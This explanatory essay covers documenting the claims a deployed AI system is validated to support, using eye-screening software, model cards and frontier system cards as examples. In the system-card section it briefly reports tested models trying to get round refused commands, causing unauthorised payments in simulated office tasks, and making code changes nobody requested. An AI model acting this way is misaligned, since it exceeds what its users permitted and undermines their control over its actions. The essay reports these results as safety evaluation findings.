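# Documenting what a deployed AI system is validated to establish

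## What a system is validated to establish, and who should say so

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen patients, rank job applicants, summarise records and search case law. Somebody reads the output (a score, a label or a page of text) and draws a claim from it, such as that a patient has an eye disease, that an applicant will probably stay a year or that a memo cites the controlling cases. Validation means finding out which of those claims the evidence supports, for which people and under what conditions. Much of it happens before a system reaches the organisation that will use it, and the claims people later draw can be broader than those anyone tested.

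The developer (called the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that builds a model or system and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses it in its own work. A deployment record is the deployer's dated statement of the claims it means to draw from the outputs, the claims the evidence supports, the evidence and its limits, and the conditions for reviewing all of these. People disagree about who can write such a statement truthfully, what it has to contain, and whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

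### One eye test and three claims

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can end in blindness. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, and its signs show in photographs of the back of the eye. In 2016 researchers at Google published a test of software that detects "referable" retinopathy in such photographs, meaning disease serious enough to send the patient to an eye specialist. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, treat this as a good example of a justified AI claim, partly because of the software's accuracy. They also point out that the disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible marks on the retina, which provide a sound account of what the images and the specialists' labels represent. They conclude that the test supports one specific task, detecting referable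 retinopathy from photographs. Further evidence is needed to show whether the software can guide referral or treatment in a particular clinic.

IDx-DR, a later product from another company, shows how narrow a well-supported claim can be. It was the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician reading the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. An independent reading centre graded separate, higher-quality photographs of the same eyes. It found "more than mild" retinopathy in 198 of the 819 people with usable results, and the software flagged 173 of those 198. After statistical adjustment, the sensitivity (the share of people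 with the disease whom the software catches) was 87.2% and the specificity (the share without it whom the software clears) was 90.7%.

That is decent support for saying that a flagged patient of this kind probably has more than mild retinopathy, but much weaker support for saying that the patient needs treatment. The software also flagged 65 people whom the reading centre had cleared, so about 27% of its positives in the trial were false. Even a correct positive does not establish a need for treatment, because it covers two groups of patients. The ophthalmologists' guidance that Abràmoff and colleagues cite recommends more frequent follow-up for moderate retinopathy without swelling of the macula, the centre of the retina, and immediate evaluation for anything worse. The federal rule for this class of software, set out in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, accordingly requires a warning that the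 device provides "a screening diagnosis only" and does not treat the disease.

What a positive means also depends on who walks into the clinic. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked Google's system after it had screened about 600,000 patients. For the most advanced retinopathy they found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. Yet only 50.7% of the patients whom the software put in that group belonged there. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. If a share *p* of patients has the disease, the chance that a positive is right is

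sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

At the Indian sites *p* was 3.7%, so the output "this patient has advanced disease" would be correct about 51% of the time. In a clinic where a fifth of the patients had advanced disease, the same output from the same software, with the same two accuracy figures, would be correct 87% of the time.

"This clinic can screen without a specialist" is a claim about a whole service. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at nine primary care sites in Thailand, where the software caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the regional retina specialists caught 84.8%. Those specialists also re-read every image during the trial as a safety mechanism, so the trial did not test a service without specialists.

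A screening programme would also need somewhere to refer people. In Brant and colleagues' sample, the software could not grade 20.9% of all photographs, or about a third of the photographs from patients over 60, and the programme refers patients whose photographs can't be graded. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, followed up 64 people referred by a clinic in Punjab. They reached 28 by phone and could confirm that nine had seen an ophthalmologist. Detecting disease in the other 55 may not have helped them. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, notes that the evidence on these systems comes mainly from studies of diagnostic accuracy, and that few trials measure what happens to patients.

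### What licenses the step from output to claim

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin supplied a useful vocabulary for this problem in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, present his model as an exchange with a challenger. Somebody asserts a claim, and the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?" The answer is the data. The challenger then asks "How do you get there?" The answer is the warrant, a general licence to infer that kind of claim from that kind of data. A qualifier such as "probably" marks how much force the warrant gives the claim. A rebuttal states the circumstances in which the warrant would not apply. Backing shows that the warrant deserves acceptance.

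CNRS's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* works through Toulmin's own example, a man called Harry. He was born in Bermuda (data), so presumably (qualifier) he is a British subject (claim), since people born in Bermuda generally are (warrant), because of certain statutes (backing), unless both his parents were aliens or he has become an American (rebuttal). The eye software fits the same pattern, and comparing two claims shows where the support ends.

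| Part of the argument | "This patient has more than mild retinopathy" | "This patient needs treatment" |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A positive output | The same positive output |
| Warrant | In adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis, photographed as in the trial, a positive output is good reason to infer the disease | Anyone with a positive output needs treatment |
| Backing | The 900-person trial | None; clinical guidance recommends follow-up for many of these patients |
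| Qualifier | Probably | Possibly |
| Rebuttal | Unless a reflection in a younger eye has passed for a lesion, or staff used an untested camera | Unless the positive is false, or the disease is moderate and the macula is not swollen |

Both arguments start from the same data, but the second needs a different warrant, which the trial does not back. A deployer who files only the accuracy figures has recorded data and backing without stating which conclusions they support.

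According to the CNRS entry, a proper qualifier reflects real rebuttals that somebody has thought of, so vague softening doesn't count. "Use with caution" fails that standard because it doesn't specify when the user should stop. The FDA's decision summary for the eye software, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, does better. It limits the software to one camera model and instructs clinics to retest or refer a patient when no result comes back. It also describes a protocol for deciding how large a change to the software requires the maker to return to the agency. In effect, the summary describes a configuration, meaning everything tested together, and an update trigger, meaning a change named in advance that reopens the claim.

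A warrant's authority also depends partly on the goals of the reasoning that uses it, as the philosopher Robert Pinto argues in work that Hitchcock and Verheij summarise. If a system misses one case in eight, its output may be good enough for inviting people to an eye examination they would otherwise skip, but it would be a poor reason to cancel an examination already booked.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

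Specialists in psychological and educational testing independently came to a similar view. Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity*, describes how validity theory changed quickly in the 1980s, culminating in a landmark 1989 chapter by Samuel Messick. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains that on the view developed by Messick and later Michael Kane, validity is a property of a proposed interpretation and use of scores. A test considered apart from any claim is neither valid nor invalid. Likewise, the phrase "a validated AI system" is incomplete until somebody adds what the system is validated to show.

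Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this argument-based approach to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They summarize it as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, which means that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*. Even inferring average performance on new cases of the same kind from a test score requires assumptions. It is enough that the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from the same population, and are plentiful. More ambitious inferences require further assumptions.

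A clinic could follow their four-step procedure like this. First, it states the inference it wants to make, such as "the software will catch nearly nine in ten of our patients with more than mild retinopathy". Second, it lists what would have to be true: similar patients, the same camera, staff with equivalent training, and the same version of the software. Third, it looks for evidence for and against each condition, and perhaps finds that its camera is a different model. Fourth, it narrows the claim or gathers the missing evidence, then repeats the process.

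On a rival account, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the correspondence view, validity does belong to the instrument, for instance because the thing measured causes the reading. They regard the two accounts as complementary, and the eye example suggests they are right. Lesions in the retina cause the patterns that the software detects, which is a large part of the reason to trust the detection claim, but this doesn't support the claim about treatment. Reynolds reports a more awkward objection from later work by Freiesleben, that the argument-based approach cannot by itself give meaning to a theoretical capability. "Legal reasoning" doesn't have an established definition like the clinical one for retinopathy, so a deployer who writes that a system is good at it has to define it before evidence can bear on the claim.

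Testers commonly distinguish three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a measurement captures the property it is claimed to capture. In the IDx-DR trial, scans of retinal thickness showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, but expert readers found it in photographs of only six of them, so a photograph with no visible swelling does not establish that there is none. Internal validity, in the broad sense used by Mukundan and colleagues, is whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship within the setting studied. A model can score well at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays by recognising which hospital took them, without having learned to identify pneumonia itself. External validity is whether a result holds for people, places, times and workflows other than those studied. An almost identical version of IDx-DR reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset,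 ten percentage points higher than in the clinics, though Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the trial's stricter reference standard.

In India, Duggal and colleagues tested three commercial algorithms on the same 250 patients, using a low-cost camera, and found specificities ranging from 14% to 96%. Another algorithm, which had FDA approval, dropped out after an interim analysis showed low specificity. Approval in one country, with one camera, was of very little use in predicting how the algorithm would perform in these clinics.

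### Intended, validated and acted-on claims

A deployer documenting what a system is validated to establish needs to distinguish three claims. The intended claim is what the deployer intends an output to show. The validated claim is one that evidence supports for a stated system, population, setting and period. The acted-on claim is what a person must be treating as true for their decision to make sense. Overreach is acting on a claim that is stronger than the validated claim or outside its scope.

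Intended and validated claims differ when the deployer reads more into the output than the validation supports. Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer whose system predicts how long staff will stay. The employer treats a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. How long people stay also depends on working conditions and what other jobs are available, so even a perfectly accurate forecast would not measure diligence. Vendors can also lead their customers to make the same mistake. Reynolds cites legal research tools that their makers advertised as free of hallucinations (invented or false content), based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

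Even when a deployer intends exactly what the evidence supports, people may act on something else. Suppose a clinic correctly tells a patient that the software did not detect more than mild retinopathy, and the patient concludes that their eyes are healthy and cancels a glaucoma check. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. The software was never meant to find glaucoma, and the FDA states this plainly in its warnings.

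People may also do less than a system's output calls for, which can make the claim they acted on seem weaker than the one intended. The clinic in Punjab intended "you should see an ophthalmologist", but most of the patients reached had not gone. The most common reason was the harvest; others lacked money, time or family support. Even someone who fully believed the result could have had good reason to stay home, so the patients' conduct doesn't reveal which claim they accepted. Educational testers have faced this problem too. O'Leary, Hattie and Griffin argue in *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* that how readers interpret a score is part of its validity, along with what the designers intended.

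### Who is in a position to say

The developer knows which images were used in the test, who graded them, and what threshold was set. It can also state general limits. For example, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* acknowledges that the system formerly called IDx-DR will miss some disease and flag some that is not there. But the developer cannot say how many cases a given clinic will miss.

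The deployer sees the local patients and the workflow. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics and found that the software's image-quality thresholds were too strict for the images that clinics with few resources could produce. The workflow varies even within one programme. At the Indian hospitals that Brant and colleagues studied, ophthalmologists examined every patient, while patients at the diabetes clinics received only a photograph and the software's grade. A case the software missed could therefore still be caught at a hospital but might not be at a clinic, so a single statement about "human review" could not accurately describe both.

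Finally, the user makes the decision and may know things about the person being screened that neither organisation does. Reynolds concludes that no single party observes the whole chain from test to outcome, and that sound studies of separate links do not necessarily show that the whole chain works. For example, a developer's accuracy trial and a clinic's attendance figures can both be correct without establishing that the screening prevents blindness.

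Deployers can also get local evidence wrong. Brant and colleagues counted only photographs on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases and made the software look more accurate. Duggal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy at the Punjab clinic, but that is impossible by their own count, in which the software flagged 124 eyes and the graders 189. They seem to have swapped the sensitivity with the specificity, which they report as 64.7%. A clinic that copied the 99.6% into its record would be stating that the software misses almost no retinopathy, when it apparently missed about a third of cases.

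No one is the obvious author of the statement, so proposals differ on who should write it and how it should be used. Some would rely on the developer's model card, a short document that reports a model's intended uses and test results. Mukundan and colleagues would require the institution that invokes the claim to make a "Validity Case" for it. Other proposals would turn the deployer's record into a permission that somebody can withdraw, or show the grounds for the claim beside each output instead of only keeping them on file. Opponents of a legal duty to document these claims doubt that the paperwork is worth its cost.

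Much of this disagreement depends on whether test evidence carries over to use, whether anyone can observe what users rely on, and whether written limits change what people do. If the evidence carries over, the developer's document gives a deployer most of what it needs. If no one can observe reliance, a deployer can state its own claims carefully and never learn that its staff act on different ones. If people ignore written limits, even an accurate record protects nobody, and the effort would be better spent on the software, the training or the referral desk.

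## The case for relying on the developer's model card or system card

In the simplest arrangement, the developer writes the statement and the deployer stays within it. Many developers already publish model cards, and some publish system cards, which cover a whole product, including the model. A clinic or law firm would read the card, check that its use falls within the stated limits, and file the card as its record.

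Relying on the developer's card makes economic sense because one careful test can serve a thousand firms that use the same model. The developer also has the test data, the people who understand the data and the computers to run the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model gives one programming score as the average of 990 attempts. A ten-person law firm won't test on that scale, and local testing can go badly wrong, as it seems to have done at the eye clinic in Punjab.

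Buyers of electronic components already rely on datasheets, which report how a part performs under different test conditions. An engineer who buys the part does not normally repeat the tests. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) point to these datasheets and propose a similar document for machine learning, hoping that a common format would let buyers compare candidate models. Buyers need that help because there are so many models to choose from. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public repository Hugging Face held more than 1.7 million by mid-2025.

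Developers may also have a commercial reason to write good cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

### What each part of a model card tells a deployer

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card after researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Those errors were discovered only after the systems were in use. A model card is a one- or two-page document with nine sections, and the paper includes a completed card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

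| Section | What the smile detector's card contains | What a deployer learns about supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1, from 2018; a neural network that first learned face recognition | Which model the evidence concerns |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos, describing photos to blind people; not detecting emotion | Which claims the developer had in mind, and some that it rules out |
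| Factors | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera and lighting might all matter; the test covered age and gender | Which differences nobody has checked |
| Metrics | Four error rates, all at a threshold of 0.5 | Which mistakes the developer counted, and at what setting |
| Evaluation data | Photographs of celebrities, as "a basic proof-of-concept" | Whom the results describe |
| Training data | Other photographs from the same collection | How different the test was from what the model had already seen |
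| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals | For which groups a claim holds, and how precisely |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures | Very little in this case; other cards might describe who suffers if a claim is wrong |
| Caveats and recommendations | No data on race or skin type | What the developer thinks still needs testing |

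Deployers can easily misread "Intended use" as a list of validated claims. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the uses as broadly or narrowly as they like, and the format doesn't require a test of each one. The smile detector's card lists describing photographs to blind people as an intended use, but the test used pictures of celebrities, which are presumably better lit and framed than the average family snapshot. The exclusion of emotion detection is better supported, because the people who labelled the photographs marked visible smiles, not whether anyone was happy. No accuracy figure computed from those labels could show that the model detects happiness.

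The "Factors" section has two parts, and a deployer should compare them. One lists factors that might change the model's performance, and the other lists the factors the developer tested. Skin type appears only in the first list. A deployer whose customers have different skin types therefore learns that the card supports no claim about whether the detector works equally well for all of them.

One of the four error rates in the "Metrics" section is the false discovery rate, the share of positive outputs that are wrong. As with the eye software, this rate depends on how common the detected feature is. Suppose the detector misses 10% of smiles and wrongly flags 10% of unsmiling faces. If half the faces are smiling, 10% of its positives are wrong. If a passport office uses it to reject smiling photographs and one applicant in twenty smiles, about 68% of the rejections would be wrong. The developer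 can publish the rates of missed smiles and wrongly flagged faces, but only the passport office can find out how many of its applicants smile.

The developer can publish the two underlying error rates, but only the passport office can find out how many of its applicants smile.

A second worked card covers software from Jigsaw that scores how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on artificial comments, made by swapping words for different groups into fixed templates. This is a good way to find out whether the word "gay" distorts the software's scores. It did in version 1, and version 5 did much better, which is a strong argument for putting the version number at the top of the card. But the test can't reliably estimate how many mistakes the software would make on a newspaper's comment page, and Mitchell and colleagues note in the card's caveats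 that the artificial comments cover only a small set of cases.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that a standard format was unlikely to prevent misleading reports in the near term. They wanted outside audits as well as cards.

### From the model to the product

In 2018, IBM researchers made a related proposal called FactSheets, in which the supplier would answer questions about an AI service as a whole. They based it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a seller formally states that a product meets a standard. Partnership on AI, a consortium that promotes documentation, reproduces some of the questions, including whether the supplier knows of "possible examples of bias, ethical issues, or other safety risks". FactSheets never became as popular as model cards, but they addressed how the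 supplier would keep the output accurate over time. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared three documentation frameworks and ten published model cards, and found that only FactSheets did this.

Meta took up the idea of documenting the whole service. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Procope, Cheema and colleagues observe that a social media feed depends on many models, some of which use other models' outputs, along with ordinary software and human reviewers. A card for any one model would not explain why a post appears at the top. Their "system card" opens with a diagram of the components. From it, readers can open each model's own card and a summary of how the other parts perform, including human review. They can then follow an example input through the system and change it to see what happens.

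Meta announced a system card pilot in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) and later released 22 cards for Facebook and Instagram. The cards are mainly guides for the public. *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, explains how the feed chooses posts and notes that its models and their inputs "change frequently". This card would be hard to use as a record of validated claims because a reader cannot tell which models were running on a given day.

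The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models adopted the name but changed the documents' purpose. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, describes their system cards as documents that turn internal test results into public claims at release. They mostly explain how the company assessed the dangers and why it went ahead with the release. A deployer instead wants to know what it may conclude from an output, though the same tests can be relevant to both questions.

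Samadi also separates the kinds of evidence that these cards mix together. A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, supports a limited claim about performance on those tasks. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, can show that a weakness exists but not that there are no others. A safety board's approval establishes that the company followed a procedure. Samadi worries that smooth prose can make all three sound like the same kind of safety conclusion.

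### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards two days apart in September 2026. Anthropic's covers one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted customers. In each section, Anthropic states which configuration it tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers one model and mostly compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

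| Claim | What the company tested | Limit the company states |
|---|---|---|
| Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than Sol | Astra on past conversations in which users had flagged an error | The error rates do not estimate those in ordinary use |
| Astra never tried to get round a refused command; Sol did in 5% of runs | The model without the product's other safeguards | Zero failures here does not show that it will respect every restriction |
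| Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol | A simulation of coding work by OpenAI's own staff | The result does not directly measure safety for outside customers |
| Mythos 5.1 solves 91% of a set of research-level mathematics problems | Maximum effort, without tools | The training data may have included some of the source papers |
| A team of Fable 5.1 agents reaches a given programming score faster than one agent | An internal version that passed some turns to another model | Only the comparison is meaningful, not the scores themselves |

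Both companies say what their results fail to show, usually next to the result. For example, a variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. Good record-keeping requires stating such limits, and a deployer could do the same in its own records.

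But a law firm might want to rely on the claim "this memo cites the controlling cases". The closest thing to evidence for that in OpenAI's card is the first row of the table, which gives the firm a reason to prefer Astra to Sol. The firm can't use it to estimate how often Astra invents a case, because OpenAI chose conversations in which earlier models had made mistakes, and most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with case law. These cards best support claims that a model is better than the last one, but a deployer usually needs to know whether the output is good enough to act on.

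The cards also change after publication. To its credit, OpenAI includes a change log in its card. On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of the alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within the bounds its developer and users have set. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the original runs incorrectly. A hospital that filed the launch-day scores would have had wrong numbers in its records and would not have known unless someone checked the card again.

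Astra scored 68.2 out of 100 on the version of HealthBench meant for clinicians. OpenAI then deducted 1.47 points for every 500 characters by which the average answer exceeded 2,000, since longer answers have more chances to earn marks. The average answer was 3,185 characters long, so the deduction was about 3.5 points and the reported score was 64.7. The adjustment is sensible for comparing models, but it has no bearing on whether a particular answer is safe to give to a patient.

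Companies' results are difficult to compare, even though comparison is one of the main attractions of a common format. One of Anthropic's research benchmarks uses an AI model as the judge, and Anthropic warns that the choice of judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of systems stays the same. On a benchmark of command-line work, Anthropic ran its models inside its own coding tool and compared them with a public result for GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI's tool. A reader can compare the two combinations of model and tool, but can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models. OpenAI cautions that scores in its older system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

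### What the audits count

Frontier system cards are unusually thorough. Most deployers who download a model get less documentation, and two recent audits measured how much less. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. (Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run or modify the model themselves.) They found a card for 498 of the 500, safety-specific fields for 376 and an explicit licence for 425. They also searched the cards for keywords from a US government list of AI risks to see what the safety material covered. Information security appeared most often, in the cards for 288 models, and harmful bias appeared in those for 183.

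Only 106 of the 500 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. Some developers write the policy into the licence, as Meta does for its Llama models. Others publish it separately, which can leave it without legal force. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up about a fifth of the sample, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Most Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights without conditions on use. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides a separate policy.

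The developer's usage policy records what the developer permits, and a deployer can easily overrate it as evidence of what its system is validated to establish. A model may be useless at screening job applicants even if the policy allows that use, and a ban may reflect legal caution more than any test result. A deployer that stays within the policy has reason to expect no complaint from the developer, but its compliance doesn't support a claim about an applicant.

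The second audit, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang's *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), rated each of 11 topics in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. The audit also found 947 different section names across the cards, with usage information under 97 of them, so cards on Hugging Face, at least, do not share a common format.

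Mamirov and colleagues then automated the job. For each of 50 models, their software searched the web for documentation on a list of items, and three language models voted on whether the coverage of each item was detailed, superficial or absent. Several leading companies scored around 80%, but most providers scored below 60%. The whole exercise cost less than $3, which is cheap enough to repeat every month. The paper gives the number of items as 23, but its own table lists 36.

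A high score in either audit shows that the developer wrote something about the topics being checked. A keyword search for "bias" will find both "we tested for bias in four languages" and "we have not tested for bias". The automated scoring gives a developer full marks on hallucinations for describing a hallucination test in detail, even if the model did terribly on it. That is reasonable for an index of transparency, which Mamirov and colleagues set out to build. But a deployer who took 80% as a measure of how far to trust the model's outputs would be making much the same mistake as the employer in the previous section, who took a forecast of how long someone would stay as a measure of diligence.

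To audit whether a card's claims are supported, someone would have to check each claim's assumptions one by one, as in Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure. That takes expertise in the subject of the claim and would cost much more than six cents a model. Chae and colleagues come closest to this kind of audit when they criticise warnings such as "may generate harmful content" that omit how the developer tested the model and what made it fail. Nobody can check a warning like that, and a deployer can't use it to decide when to stop.

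Their data also give little support to the hope that the market will reward good cards. Among the 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance language the documentation contained. The amount depended instead on who made the model, with a lot in Meta's and Google's cards and little in Qwen's. This doesn't flatly contradict the earlier finding that cards have a moderate effect on downloads, because all 500 models were already very popular and a keyword count is a crude measure of quality. Still, if users strongly preferred well-documented models, some sign of that preference should have appeared even among these popular models.

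### The system on the card and the system in use

The main objection to relying on cards applies even to excellent ones. A developer tests a particular configuration. The deployer then writes its own instructions to the model, connects its own documents and tools, chooses its own settings and has its own staff use the result. The card supports a claim about the deployer's system only if none of those differences matters to the claim, and the developer can't show that because it doesn't know what the differences are.

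Anthropic's card shows how large they can be. Fable 5.1 scored 86.2% on a test of reading specialised charts when it could crop the image and run code, and 42.6% when it could not. A firm that copied the first figure into its record and then gave staff a plain chat window would be roughly doubling the accuracy it could expect on that test. The safeguards may matter too. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the command-line benchmark and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although the two share identical weights. (With a standard error of nearly two points on each score, chance could account for part of that gap.)

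A deployer who raises a model's effort setting to be safe can get worse results. According to its card, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort on a test of code changes that a project could accept without edits. It did worse at higher settings because it started making small changes that nobody had asked for. An instruction to be brief reduced the problem, but Anthropic reported the scores without it to avoid altering the official test.

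OpenAI's results for simulated office work also show the effect of instructions. By default, the model users get follows a confirmation policy, which sets out when it should stop and ask for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 8.0% of cases with the policy and 18.8% without it. For Astra, the figures were 3.0% and 3.4%. The importance of one paragraph of instructions therefore depends on the model, and a deployer who replaces that paragraph can't assume that what held for last year's model still applies.

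A single document may even report safety and capability results for different configurations. For an update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most usage happens there, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are defensible, but a deployer who runs the model at the highest setting has no safety results for that configuration.

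A new version can also arrive soon after the last. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for version 5.1, and the new version has its own system card. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these documents, concentrates on what is new in the card in his commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is sensible, since the previous card was more than 200 pages long, but a deployer would have to know its own validated claims quite well to recognise which changes affect them.

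Open-weight models add another difficulty because the deployer or an intermediary may retrain them. Chae and colleagues note that many such models were also trained on other models' outputs, and that cards rarely disclose this in any standard way. A deployer may therefore not be able to tell where a model's behaviors came from, or which upstream card would describe them.

The objection is much weaker for a complete product that the developer sells for one narrow task. A clinic that follows the FDA's terms for the IDx-DR eye software is using something very close to what the trial tested. Its patients may still differ from those in the trial, as the Indian results showed, but the clinic has only a few things left to check. The objection is strongest for general-purpose models, because customers buy them to build things the developer hasn't seen.

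Defenders of cards accept much of this and propose better cards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, at the software company Red Hat, compare a model to an engine, which can't move without the rest of the car. They want a card for the complete system, written and kept up to date by whoever assembles it. The card would give each known safety hazard an identification number, as the software industry already does for security flaws, and record which hazards the developer has fixed. Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every high-impact model should report in a machine-readable format. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that would disclose a model's ancestry and the conditions under which its safe behaviour breaks down.

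Some developers are reducing the gap between the card and the system a customer runs by publishing cards for narrower products. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed separate cards for an image generator, a cybersecurity model and a classifier for child abuse images, along with addenda for individual updates.

These proposals would help with several of the problems above. If cards were machine-readable, the hospital with the outdated HealthBench score could have received an alert on the day of the correction. If hazards were numbered, a deployer could look up whether its version has a known fault, as its IT department does for security flaws. A short list of standard fields would make it obvious when a developer had left one blank.

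They would do less for the law firm. A perfect card could report how often the model invents a case at each effort setting, both when it answers from memory and when it searches a particular database. It still couldn't include the firm's own instructions, the gaps in the firm's own database, or whether its junior lawyers check the citations. Procope and colleagues found a similar problem at Meta, even though the company was documenting its own systems and had access to every part. System cards took a lot of manual work and went out of date whenever a model was retrained or replaced.

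A small firm that can't test anything can still rely on the card honestly if it claims less. For example, OpenAI's card supports the claim that "the developer found fewer factual errors than in its previous model." That may be a good enough reason to let staff use Astra for first drafts that they will check line by line, but it doesn't justify skipping the checks.

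## The case for making the deployer justify each claim

An employer that rejects applicants because of a score must justify a stronger claim about its software than a law firm that checks every draft line by line, because each rejection depends on a claim about a particular person. The employer can't expect much help from the seller. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites an investigation of 18 companies that sold algorithmic pre-employment assessments, only one of which had published validation studies for its models.

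Mukundan and colleagues would require the employer to justify each claim. Their proposed instrument, the Validity Case, is a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that shapes how an institution treats people. It includes unwritten claims, such as one a manager infers from a screen that shows low scores in red. They intend it for any public or private service that materially affects people's rights or opportunities.

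### What goes into a Validity Case

The institution must substantiate the claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence goes, and give the people affected an effective way to challenge the result and have it corrected. Mukundan and colleagues turn these duties into seven questions and work through a fuller version of their hiring example. The employer now wants to automatically reject anyone the model predicts will leave within a year. The model did well on past employees hired under the previous recruitment process, and managers again read a low score as poor diligence.

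| Question | What this employer would have to explain |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | Which jobs and applicants the forecast covers, and whether "leaving" includes dismissal |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | How the employment records came about, and whose outcomes are missing from them |
| What could undermine the inference? | Other reasons for short stays, such as bad shifts or better offers nearby |
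| Why does the evidence apply here? | Why past employees are a fair comparison for today's applicants |
| What reliance is justified? | Whether automatic rejection does more good than the alternatives, such as a work-sample test |
| Who must answer a challenge? | Who is responsible at the vendor and the employer, and which reviewer can set the score aside and change the decision |
| When must reliance change? | Which failures or changes reopen the case, who can suspend the model, and what happens to people already rejected |

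The vendor would supply evidence of what the model can do and where it fails. The employer would have to justify using it on these applicants and with this rejection rule. A designated assessor would then judge whether the evidence supports that use. The assessor should be independent if the consequences are severe or the employer has reason to want a particular answer. The assessor would not be allowed to average the answers into a single score, because excellent accuracy doesn't make up for having no definition of diligence.

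Much of this exists already as advice. NIST's *Measure*, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, tells organisations to document construct, internal and external validity, and it lists "hireability" and "honesty" among the things that developers measure only through proxies. Mukundan and colleagues add a required response to each of four possible findings:

- If nobody can give the claim a defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate it or withdraw it.
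- If the meaning is clear but the evidence is thin, the institution must get better evidence, narrow the use or hold off. It may not treat its own uncertainty as proof of something bad about the person.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may go ahead within those limits, with monitoring and enforceable restrictions, so long as the use is otherwise lawful.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails, the institution must suspend the affected use, find out how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions.

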